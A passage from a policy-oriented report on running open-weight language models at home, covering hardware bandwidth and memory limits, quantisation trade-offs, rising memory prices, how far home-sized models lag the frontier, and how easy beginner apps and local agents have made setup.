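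Mixture-of-experts models fall much further short of their ceiling. In the same tests, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, reached 128 tokens a second. At 4 bits it would read about 1.5 GB per token, which gives a ceiling of around 400 tokens a second. The gap is probably because the processor's other work does not shrink along with the amount of weights it reads. It still has to select the experts, do the arithmetic, read the working memory and start each step of the program. Reading the weights takes only two or three milliseconds per token, so these jobs take up most of the time.

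The same effect makes bandwidth a poor guide for comparing machines' speeds. Tom's Hardware tested an older Mac Studio, with an M4 Max chip, against the DGX Spark's chip and a similar one from AMD. The Mac had twice the memory bandwidth of either but generated only 27 to 82 per cent more tokens per second, depending on the model.

Software can matter more than either. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* tested GLM 5.3 Flash, a recent open-weight model, on an M5 Ultra with 256 GB of memory. Switching to a different program and a version of the model prepared for Apple's chips made it write three times as fast on average on the same machine. An owner who installs the most familiar program may get only a third of the speed the hardware can reach.

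Some models can also exceed the calculated ceiling, because the formula assumes that the machine reads the weights once for each token. Qwen 3.8 27B has a small additional component that drafts the next few tokens with little computation. The full model then checks the whole draft in a single pass and keeps only the tokens that match what it would have written. If each pass yields two tokens on average, the ceiling doubles, so a DGX Spark could write up to 30 tokens a second with this model instead of 15. The gain is largest for predictable text such as routine code. For some models, the drafting component is a separate file that needs additional memory. Tom's Hardware could not fit the drafting file for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside a 2-bit version of the model, even in 256 GB.

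None of this covers the first stage, in which the machine processes the user's text. That stage hardly matters for a short question, but it can take most of the time when a model works through long documents or a large collection of code. When Tom's Hardware tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to start responding to the longest texts. Two linked DGX Sparks, running different software, took less than five minutes. A model can therefore be fast enough for chat on a home machine but too slow to be practical there as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself.

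### Why the largest models remain outside the home

iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips to run Kimi K3. That is advice for companies that want to serve many customers quickly, and a single user can manage with much less. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, a heavily compressed version ran on four such chips at 36 tokens a second. Four data-centre chips are still not household equipment, so the question is whether anyone can shrink the model enough for the largest machine a person might have at home.

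Unsloth's measurements show what each step costs.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Same most likely token as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, mostly 4 bits | 1,560 GB | – | 1.46 |
| 2 bits | 861 GB | 90% | 1.74 |
| 1 bit | 594 GB | 79% | 2.58 |
| Narrower 1-bit format | 466 GB | 66% | 4.49 |

Only the last version fits in a 512 GB Mac Studio. It chooses a different token from the original about one time in three, and someone who runs it has a much weaker model under the same name. (Unsloth does not name the model it used to test the narrower format, but the size and scores match Kimi K3's.) Unsloth has also published Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in this format. It shrinks from 4.9 TB to 397 GB, so it fits too, though Unsloth was still testing how well it works.

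Another approach is to remove part of the model. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by the developer qtum, reports that Kimi K3 uses its experts very unevenly. In one layer, the router selected the busiest expert 57,948 times during a test run and the least busy only 52 times. By deleting the 64 least important experts in each layer, qtum reduced a 1-bit version from 540 to 503 GiB (a GiB is 7 per cent larger than a GB). A computer sold with "512 GB" of memory generally has 512 GiB, so the file would leave less than 9 GiB for the operating system and working memory. qtum ran it on a server with eight data-centre chips and 2 TB of memory, not on a Mac. The perplexity barely changed, but qtum measured it on only about 6,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, which would not reveal damage to rarer languages or specialised subjects.

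Some people have also left most of a mixture-of-experts model on the disk and read in each expert when the router selects it. Willison (2026) reported that one developer had run Kimi K2.5 this way on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and that another had run a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an iPhone. This method removes the memory limit, but the speed formula still applies, with the disk's much lower bandwidth in place of the memory's. The iPhone generated 0.6 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take more than eight minutes, and a model that reasons at length first would take hours.

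The most practical way to run Kimi K3 at full quality outside a data centre is to link several computers. Apple (2026) recommends a cluster for the largest open-weight models, although it advertises the new Mac Studio as bringing "frontier-class" models to a desk. Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each have 2 TB of memory in total, enough for the complete model. Tom's Hardware tested a Mac Studio with 256 GB that cost $12,300, so four with 512 GB would cost more than $49,000.

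Even then, the speed would be modest. Moonshot's 4-bit format covers the experts but not the parts that the model uses for every token. Based on qtum's breakdown of the file, Kimi K3 as released reads about 136 GB per token, compared with 52 GB if every part were stored at 4 bits. At 1.2 TB/s, that allows at most about 9 tokens a second. Apple says that four linked machines work up to three times as fast as one, which would raise the limit to between 20 and 30 tokens a second.

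A data centre also has the advantage, which no home user can copy, of serving many people at the same time. The host can read the model's weights once and use them to produce a token for each person. In Unsloth's test of Qwen 3.8 27B, the 4-bit version generated 134 tokens a second with one request at a time. With 64 requests together it generated 4,407 in total, so each user still received 69. A hosting company can divide the cost of an expensive machine among all those customers, while the owner of a home cluster pays for all of it and leaves it idle for most of the day.

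Ordinary people can therefore use Kimi K3 only through a host, while Qwen 3.8 27B runs well on a gaming PC or a Mac with 24 GB of memory. Mixture-of-experts models of roughly 100 billion to a trillion parameters fall in between, and a small number of enthusiasts can already run them at home.

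## Which hardware improvements would let ordinary people run stronger models?

More memory would do the most to help households run larger models, but memory became several times more expensive in 2026. So far, home users have gained more from better models than from better hardware. Hardware improvements make existing copies of a withdrawn model easier to run, regardless of any law on new releases. A better model can replace the withdrawn one only if developers keep publishing them.

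### What each improvement would change

| Improvement | Limit it eases | Likely gain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger unified memory | Size of model that fits | Twice the memory holds about twice the parameters | On sale, at high prices |
| Faster or stacked memory | Writing speed | Twice the bandwidth allows up to twice the speed | Next top gaming card perhaps in 2027 or 2028; stacked memory goes mostly to data centres |
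| 4-bit arithmetic in the chip | Time to process the user's text | Up to about four times faster than 16-bit arithmetic | On sale |
| AI processors in phones and laptops | Processing time and battery use | Little change in model size or writing speed | On sale |
| Reading weights from storage | Size of model that fits | Models much larger than the memory, at a few tokens a second or fewer | Possible now, for skilled users |
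| Linking home machines | Size and speed | Two machines give twice the memory and up to 1.7 times the performance | On sale |

The size of model a machine can hold grows almost in proportion to its unified memory. According to ASCII.jp's *NVIDIA、64GB版「DGX Spark」約79万円から 128GB版の発売時より高価格に*, NVIDIA rates the 64 GB version of its DGX Spark for models of up to 100 billion parameters and the 128 GB version for up to 200 billion. Multiplayer.it's *DGX Spark* notes that competing machines with AMD chips offer up to 192 GB, which would hold a model of about 300 billion parameters at the same ratio.

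This much memory is also reaching laptops. The Tom's Guide article *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'* reported that Dell, HP, Lenovo and others expected to ship Windows laptops with 128 GB and the Spark's processor in autumn 2026. Someone who bought one for games or office work would own a machine that can hold gpt-oss-120B. But if the laptops have the Spark's memory bandwidth, a dense model that filled the memory would generate only about two tokens a second.

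Faster memory lets a machine generate text more quickly but doesn't make room for a larger model. If the Spark's memory were as fast as the RTX 5090's, its maximum speed with Qwen 3.8 27B would rise from 15 tokens a second to about 100, and a dense model filling all 128 GB could run at 14 tokens a second.

Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which offers both high capacity and speed because manufacturers stack memory chips and connect the stack to the processor through a very wide channel. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that the current generation of HBM cost more than four times as much in the second quarter of 2025 as DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. Home products are unlikely to get much HBM while data centres will pay that price.

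Gaming cards may not improve soon either. Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* expected no successor before 2028, although TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* reported a rumour that one would arrive in 2027. NVIDIA has reportedly paused a planned refresh of its current cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

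Storing a model's weights as 4-bit numbers saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic on older chips, which have to expand each weight to a longer number before multiplying. The Spark can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, at an advertised maximum of one quadrillion operations a second.

Hardware support for 4-bit arithmetic mainly helps in the first stage, when the machine processes the user's text. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 5.4 quadrillion operations to process 100,000 tokens. At its advertised maximum speed, the Spark would take about 5 seconds. If speed halves each time the numbers double in length, the same work would take about 22 seconds at 16 bits. Real machines are much slower than either figure suggests, but the roughly fourfold difference is why the feature matters for long documents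 and agents. It hardly affects how fast the model writes its answer, because the processor is usually waiting for memory while the model writes.

The AI processors now built into phones and laptops do arithmetic quickly and use less power, so the user waits less for the first word and the battery lasts longer. But a phone with 70 GB/s of memory bandwidth, running a 4-billion-parameter model that takes up about 2.2 GB, cannot write more than about 32 tokens a second, however fast its AI processor is. It would also need more memory to run a larger model.

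In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman, who founded a company that sells local AI software, claims that an iPhone can already run a model as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. Osman names neither the model nor a test. Figures collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, support the claim only in part. A 4-billion-parameter model that Tencent released in August 2025 scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering a much wider range of subjects, it scored 52 per cent, compared with GPT-4o's 74 per cent.

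When a computer reads weights from storage, the drive's speed limits how fast the model can write. A fast home drive reads about 14 GB/s, and Kimi K2.5 needs 16 GB of weights per token at 4 bits, so reading them all from the drive would produce slightly less than one token a second. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory helps. If the computer found 80 per cent of the weights it needed there, it could write about four tokens a second, still well below a usable speed. Drives may get cheaper before memory does. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) expected supplies of flash, the chips inside these drives, to loosen in the second half of 2027.

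Linking machines adds memory and speed. NVIDIA claims that two connected Sparks deliver up to 1.7 times the performance of one, and it has made them easier to set up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* describes a tool that automates the connection and another that downloads and starts a model across the linked machines. The main obstacle is cost. Two 64 GB Sparks ($4,999 each) cost more than one 128 GB machine ($7,000 to $9,000), though they have twice the bandwidth. Holding the full Kimi K3 in memory would take at least thirteen of the larger machines, which would cost more than $90,000.

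### Gains from better models

Someone who kept the same computer could still have run a much better model each year. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 26 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question, which is about the same as guessing. A DeepSeek model of almost the same size, released ten months later, scored 61 per cent. Both run on an ordinary laptop, so none of the improvement came from hardware.

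Hardware improved more slowly. The largest memory on an NVIDIA gaming card grew from 24 GB (RTX 4090, 2022) to 32 GB (RTX 5090, 2025). Epoch calculates that this raised the largest model one card could hold from about 27 billion parameters to about 40 billion.

Osman makes a similar comparison with an older card, the RTX 3090 from 2020, which once ran Llama 2 and now runs Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. He says these surpass the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, again without naming a test. He also cites the "densing law", a finding published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the number of parameters a model needs for a given benchmark score halved about every three and a half months. The finding comes from a comparison of 51 open models on five benchmarks. These were base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, so the same rate may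 not apply to long tasks such as programming a whole application.

If a government managed to restrict a whole class of models, home users could no longer count on smaller models of equal ability and would have to wait for better hardware. Suppose it withdrew a model that needs 300 GB of memory and stopped developers from publishing new ones of similar ability. If top gaming cards kept gaining memory at the rate they did between 2022 and 2025, it would take more than fifteen years for a single card to hold the model. That is a crude extrapolation from two products, and a large Mac can already hold such a model, for those who can afford one. If developers instead kept publishing and the densing law held, a model of equal ability would fit on a 32 GB card in about eleven months.

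If a restriction also covered a model's successors, most households would have to rely on the slower kind of progress, though people could still compress the old model further or find faster ways to run it.

### Why cheaper AI also helps the leaders

Cheaper computing and better methods don't necessarily let small users catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model of the cost of training:

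**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into the performance of the trained model. Both improve over time, as NVIDIA and its competitors sell more computation per dollar and researchers find ways to get the same performance with less computation.

Hardware improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also let everyone, including those with the largest budgets, get better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

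Pilz and colleagues illustrate how access spreads using three actors and an unnamed ability, Capability X. A large company gains X first, a smaller company gains it after further improvements, and an individual gains it later still. By then, the large company can train models far beyond X, so the individual is no closer to the frontier.

Past examples suggest how quickly training costs can fall. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The amount of computation a dollar buys on graphics chips used in AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, while better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, those trends would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months.

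The leaders' advantage grows when they increase their spending faster than everyone else, as the largest AI companies have done, or keep their best methods secret. It shrinks when performance on a task has little room left to improve. Programs could already recognise more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders almost nothing that others lacked.

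All of this concerns training, which a household using an open-weight model does not have to pay for because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, publishing a model's weights lets others skip that investment. But the same reasoning applies to running models, with a household's hardware budget in place of the training budget. As models become more efficient, a laptop can do what once required a server, and a data centre can run a much stronger model.

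The access effect is the problem for anyone trying to keep a particular ability out of ordinary people's reach. If a model can give a novice useful help with a weapon, a better model in a data centre doesn't make that help less useful. The better model matters only if someone uses it for defence.

### How far do home models lag behind?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that could run on a single gaming card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. It calculated the largest model each top card could hold, assuming 4-bit weights, a text of about 8,000 tokens and some memory for other software. It then collected scores for the best open-weight models below that size and for the best models overall, fitted a trend line to each group, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

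| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined results of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The lag was much longer on LM Arena, where users judge the answers. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag on those tests. On LM Arena, however, home-sized models were gaining 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

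Epoch's calculation could also overestimate the size of the model that fits on a card. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens, and with the model design Epoch assumed, the working memory would then take up 15 GiB of the card. That would reduce the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs need less working memory. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, needs only about 1.3 GB for 20,000 tokens.

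Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the estimate for 2026 models, but it has since published scores that allow a rough check. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the frontier had passed the Qwen model's level at least ten months earlier, which is towards the long end of the 2025 range. The comparison is uncertain because the Qwen model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and the upper end would match the frontier of August 2025.

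Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that they lagged it by an average of four months between January and late May 2026 (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no private model was significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

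Epoch gives two reasons why the gap may be larger than this. Leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see and train for. The lag on these tests appears to be roughly eight to ten months, compared with four to six on public ones. Some of that difference may come from hosting companies running the open models badly during testing, but the four-month figure still looks too low.

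Others think the gap is closing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three periods and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy to separate the best models. They found that with each new period, open models took about half as long as before to match the private model that began it. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current period of AI agents.

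The two findings can both be true because Epoch measures the average distance from a moving frontier, while Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match one fixed model. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks don't capture everything, since they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score.

Both estimates also fit households poorly, because the open models closest to the frontier have grown much faster than home computers. The largest leading open model had 405 billion parameters in July 2024 and 2.8 trillion in July 2026, almost seven times as many. A four-month lag therefore applies to people using a hosting service, while a household with one good gaming card is probably closer to a year behind.

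### Why home AI hardware became more expensive

Epoch described the RTX 5090 as a card costing less than $2,500, but by autumn 2026 its price had risen well above that. The cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, more than three times the launch price of $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Some sellers asked $12,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. Even the RTX 5080, which has half the memory, cost twice its launch price.

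Less expensive cards also rose in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compared the lowest available prices in ten countries and found that graphics cards had become 35 per cent more expensive in three months.

The 128 GB DGX Spark went on sale at $3,999. NVIDIA raised the price to $4,699 in February 2026, citing the worldwide memory shortage, and by October it had reached $6,950. NVIDIA responded by offering a cheaper machine with half the memory (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*). At $4,999, it still cost $1,000 more than the 128 GB machine had at launch.

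Memory chips can account for most of the Spark's price increase of about $2,950. Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* reported that the contract price of a 2 GB DDR5 chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A machine with 128 GB needs 64 such chips, so their cost would have risen by roughly $2,500, from about $560 to $3,070, over a similar period to the Spark's increase. The Spark uses a different type of memory, so the comparison is approximate.

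The effect is much greater for the largest models. Enough of these chips to hold Kimi K3 as released would have cost about $6,800 at the October 2025 price and $37,000 at the later price, not including processors.

The main cause is the construction of AI data centres. In October 2025, TrendForce expected cloud companies to put more memory in each server to run larger models, which would prolong the shortage. Data centres also need HBM, which uses more manufacturing capacity than ordinary memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the three largest manufacturers, have moved production from consumer products to HBM and server memory, which earn them more.

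Long contracts favour the largest buyers. Thomas reported in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028* that Micron had sold 75 per cent of its 2027 supply by mid-November 2026. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. The companies that host models are therefore making it more expensive for households to run their own.

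### When might prices fall?

TrendForce's main forecast is that contract prices for ordinary memory will level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in early 2028. If demand from server makers weakens more than expected, the fall could begin in late 2027. The consultancy Sigmaintell similarly expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, according to *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026).

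Manufacturers expect the shortage to last longer. The chief executive of TeamGroup, which makes memory modules, does not expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028. Micron's chief executive said supply would be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Hynix expected the shortage to continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026).

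Digitec's *Trendforce* offers several explanations for the disagreement. TrendForce used signs of weaker demand that appeared only in the last quarter of 2026, after some of the manufacturers' statements. Timing cannot explain everything, though, because Micron repeated its view in November. TrendForce also forecast the price of ordinary memory, while the manufacturers were talking about the whole market, including HBM. Finally, manufacturers have an interest in predicting a long shortage because it helps them in price negotiations, which makes TrendForce's forecast somewhat more persuasive.

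Even if the DDR5 chip's price fell by half from its September 2026 level, it would still be almost three times what it was a year earlier. Hardware for running models at home will therefore probably remain expensive until at least 2028, unless demand for AI data centres drops sharply.

### Will a model like GLM-5.2 fit on one gaming card by late 2027?

At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called the estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits it needs about 372 GB of memory, and Osman says it can run on a server with eight professional graphics cards.

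Osman is predicting that someone will publish a new model with the same ability as GLM-5.2 in a much smaller file. The prediction cannot refer to GLM-5.2 itself, because even if its weights filled all 32 GB of the card, leaving no working memory, each weight would have to fit in about a third of a bit. Compressing Kimi K3 to around one bit per weight already does serious damage.

Epoch calculates that the card can hold about 40 billion parameters, so the new model would have to be almost 19 times smaller than GLM-5.2, which requires a little more than four halvings. The densing law gives one estimate of how long those would take, and Osman's own history gives another. He says it took about 21 months to get from Llama 3 405B to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that surpassed it, which works out to one halving every 5.4 months.

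The table applies both rates starting in June 2026, around when GLM-5.2 appeared. It includes a typical 16 GB laptop, which can comfortably run a model with about 8 billion parameters.

| Time for the required size to halve | One RTX 5090 | Typical laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (densing law) | autumn 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 5.4 months (Llama 3 to Qwen) | spring 2028 | spring 2029 |

Osman's date is therefore plausible, but it is conservative only if the faster rate continues. He also has a commercial interest in people running models at home. As evidence of his record, he says he predicted in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would soon run on one professional card, and that this happened by March, but he doesn't name a test that would let others check.

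Epoch's 2025 estimate that models for one graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months suggests an even earlier date. If that lag holds, one of these models should match GPT-5.2, a private model from December 2025, by December 2026. That is about a year before Osman expects a home model to match GLM-5.2, which Cloutier and colleagues found had passed GPT-5.2. Even Osman, an enthusiast for home AI, expects slower progress than the benchmark trend implies, so the trend probably makes small models look better than they are.

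Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as equal ability. Osman says that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 only two or three months after the larger model's release. Qwen's published results support this for some programming tests, but the larger model still scored higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts, and better training may not fully compensate. In 2027, a small model could match GLM-5.2 at writing code but still store far fewer facts about chemistry or medicine.

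Long tasks add to the difficulty because they need more memory. At the maximum text length, Qwen 3.8 27B and its working memory need about 35 GB, more than the RTX 5090 has. A 40-billion-parameter model could therefore have trouble with the long projects people use GLM-5.2 for.

Even if Osman is right about the technology, most households can't afford a $6,599 card. Ordinary people are more likely to run a model of this kind on a laptop, which at these rates would become possible in 2028 or 2029. It could take longer if expensive memory leads manufacturers to sell laptops with less of it.

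## How much skill does running a model take?

In 2022, the researcher Ben Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people in the world had the skill to run the language model BLOOM by themselves, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 45,000. One-click programs have since made skill a minor obstacle for any model that fits on a home computer. Skill still matters for models that don't fit, for long tasks and when something goes wrong.

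### Where the figure of 5,000 came from

To run BLOOM independently, a user had to copy the weights to a machine they owned or rented. The cheapest efficient choice was to rent one with eight data-centre graphics chips, at about $10 an hour. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's research, a computer science graduate in the top 1 per cent could do this if they had passed a course on language processing with deep learning and could spend three months on the problem.

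Cottier reached his estimate of 5,000 by multiplying a number of computer science graduates by two shares of 1 per cent each. Raising either share to 10 per cent would have given 50,000. For the lower bound, he rounded the 73 infrastructure engineers counted in his case studies up to 100. For the upper bound, he used BLOOM's download count, about 15,000 a month for three months. This is a poor upper bound because many people who could have run BLOOM had no reason to download it, and download counts include repeats.

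Cottier later doubted that the task was so hard. When a reader asked why BLOOM should be harder to run than other open source software, he replied that the hardest part was probably spreading the model across several chips, and that running it on the right rented machine might take almost no work. He had not tried it. An earlier draft gave a higher number, which he lowered after an objection from someone at an AI laboratory who was not a machine-learning practitioner.

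Money was a separate obstacle. The $10 hourly rate required a three-month commitment, which comes to about $22,000. Cottier thought perhaps tens to hundreds of individuals could afford to run BLOOM for a year.

Cottier's prediction has held up better than his estimate. He thought that once a model's weights were public, someone would very likely build and share a convenient way to use them, since only one person needs a motive to do so, and many more people could then run the model. This was already partly true of BLOOM, which Cottier could use in a text box on a web page as soon as he had opened a Hugging Face account with an email address. He concluded that policy should concentrate on who can develop such models, because using them was much cheaper than developing them and harder to control.

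### What a beginner does in 2026

Ollama's founders built their program because open models were free to download but hard to get working, according to Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026). The program let users run a model by typing a single command. Newer programs don't require users to type any commands.

Suppose someone with a recent 16 GB Mac wants a private chatbot and chooses MTPLX, a program for running models on Apple's computers. They download the app from its website and drag it into the Applications folder, as with any other Mac program. The app checks the Mac's chip and memory and recommends a model that fits, in this case Ternary Bonsai 2 27B from the company Prism ML. The model has 27 billion parameters but allows each weight only three possible values. The 8.85 GB file takes about 12 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection.

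MTPLX then installs the other software it needs and runs the model at several settings to find the fastest one for that Mac. The user types a question into a chat window and gets an answer, without having opened a command line or compared file formats. The chat also accepts files and can search the web.

Choosing a model by hand takes much more knowledge. NVIDIA advises developers to work out how much memory they need, shortlist models by their benchmark scores, pick the compressed format that suits their software and test the candidates on their own questions. MTPLX replaces most of these steps with a rule based mainly on memory. A recent Mac with less than 16 GB gets a 4-billion-parameter model, one with 32 GB gets Qwen 3.8 27B, and one with 256 GB gets a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters.

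Windows users have a similar option. El Balad's *كمبيوترك يتحول إلى منصة ذكاء اصطناعي.. تعرف على أداة Llama for Windows* describes Llama for Windows, a small program from Hugging Face and the developers of llama.cpp, the engine inside many local AI apps. The program sits in the taskbar, shows the size of each suggested model, downloads one with a click and opens a chat page in the browser.

LM Studio, another popular program, has a search tool that shows which models suit the user's Mac, according to 9to5Mac's *LM Studio expands beyond chat with Bionic, a new AI agent app*. But the review *LM Studio Bionic* calls its model selector overwhelming for anyone who doesn't already know what to look for. A program that recommends one model probably suits a beginner better than one that offers a long list.

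Deleting a model from Hugging Face would break the easy download through these menus, because MTPLX keeps its catalogue there and Llama for Windows takes its suggested models from there. But MTPLX can also load models from other folders and external drives, so someone who received a compatible copy from a friend would only have to change a setting. Getting a version with its safeguards already removed takes no skill either.

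### Ready-made agents

A chatbot is easier to set up than an agent. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* explains that people who build their own local agent usually have to find and configure an engine to run the model, a "harness" that lets it plan and use tools, a sandbox (a sealed-off area where it can run code) and connectors to outside services such as email. They also have to make these parts work together.

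In August 2026, the AI search company Perplexity put all of this into one app, called Portable Computer. It can read files on the user's computer, search the web, run commands and work with services such as Gmail and Google Drive. When a step is too hard for the local model, the app asks the user's permission to send that step to a stronger model in the cloud.

Portable Computer, Perplexity's local AI agent, first ran on the DGX Spark and other Linux machines, and a Windows version followed in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows, but only for RTX GPUs*, the Windows app downloads a model with one click but requires an NVIDIA graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory and a paid Perplexity subscription.

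That subscription makes Portable Computer less independent than most local software. The model runs at home, but the user still has an account with Perplexity, which could remove a model from the menu. Perplexity also planned to let users connect their own models, so those who know how could keep using one it had removed.

The closest thing to a computer sold for this purpose is RTX Spark, a new range of Windows PCs with the DGX Spark's processor, which NVIDIA describes as "purpose-built for personal agents". In *Sparks Fly* (2026), NVIDIA also promised simpler local set-up in the agents Portable Computer, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. NVIDIA announced the computers and the agents as separate products, so a buyer may still have to install an agent.

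Adel el Hallak, who manages AI products at NVIDIA, told Tom's Guide that companies making agent software were replacing typed installation commands with installers like those people remember from Windows. NVIDIA profits if that persuades people to buy its hardware, but MTPLX and Llama for Windows show that the change has already happened for chatbots.

### What still stops a beginner

Kimi K3 is too large for a household computer, so the makers of local software now host the largest models. The Next Web reports that Ollama's cloud runs models too big for a laptop, including versions of GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, and that users set them up the same way as a local model (*Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*). LM Studio also offers hosted models in Bionic, its agent app, to users who create an account and arrange payment (LM Studio, 2026).

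Using a very large model this way takes no more skill than using a small one, but only while somebody hosts it. If every host withdrew the model, a beginner would again have to rent a machine with several data-centre chips and set it up, roughly as Cottier described. Someone could package that process too, but each user would still have to pay for the machine.

**Long tasks.** On a Mac with 16 GB of memory, MTPLX limits the recommended model to 8,192 tokens of text at once, and its developer says agents need at least 18 GB. A beginner can therefore have a working chatbot on a machine that cannot run an agent. The developer tested the 16 GB setting by restricting a 128 GB Mac, so a real 16 GB Mac may behave differently.

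Agents on better hardware still make mistakes. Perplexity tested Portable Computer on 53 tasks involving research, financial analysis and documents. With Qwen 3.8 27B on a DGX Spark, it scored 82.6 per cent, compared with 77.6 for a rival called Pi and 74.0 for Hermes, according to TechSpot. Perplexity designed the test, so its lead means little. But all three fell well short of full marks, even though specialists had presumably set them up properly. Such errors are hard to notice for a user who turned to the agent because they lacked the knowledge to do the task.

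A better app doesn't make up for a weak model. Bitdoze's *LM Studio Bionic Review* (2026), based on tests with a 24 GB Mac mini, found that the quality of Bionic's programming depended almost entirely on which model the user loaded.

Fedora Magazine's *Run your first local AI model on Fedora with Ollama* is a guide for people with no experience of AI. It has them ask a small DeepSeek model to multiply 17 by 6. On the laptop used to test the guide, Ollama ran models on the Intel processor's built-in graphics chip and produced nonsense. Fixing this meant opening a system settings file in a text editor, adding a line that hides the graphics chip from Ollama, and restarting the program. A reader of a Linux magazine can follow those steps, but someone who had never edited a settings file would more likely decide that the model was useless.

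Graphical apps have faults too. LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) lists October and November fixes for stuck downloads, wrong graphics settings for some models, crashes at startup, automatic downloads of updates that didn't suit the computer, and assistants that stopped unexpectedly after the app had summarised a long chat. New versions came out every week or two, so many of these problems should be short-lived, but a beginner who meets one on the first day may not try again.

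### Can an AI assistant do the installing?

Many of these faults can be fixed by finding the right instruction and typing it in the right place, which AI assistants do well. The owner of the Fedora laptop could describe the garbled answer to a hosted chatbot, which would probably suggest turning off the graphics chip. LM Studio supplies a ready-made prompt that has Bionic read its own manual so that the user can ask questions about it. MTPLX includes a tool that checks the installation for problems.

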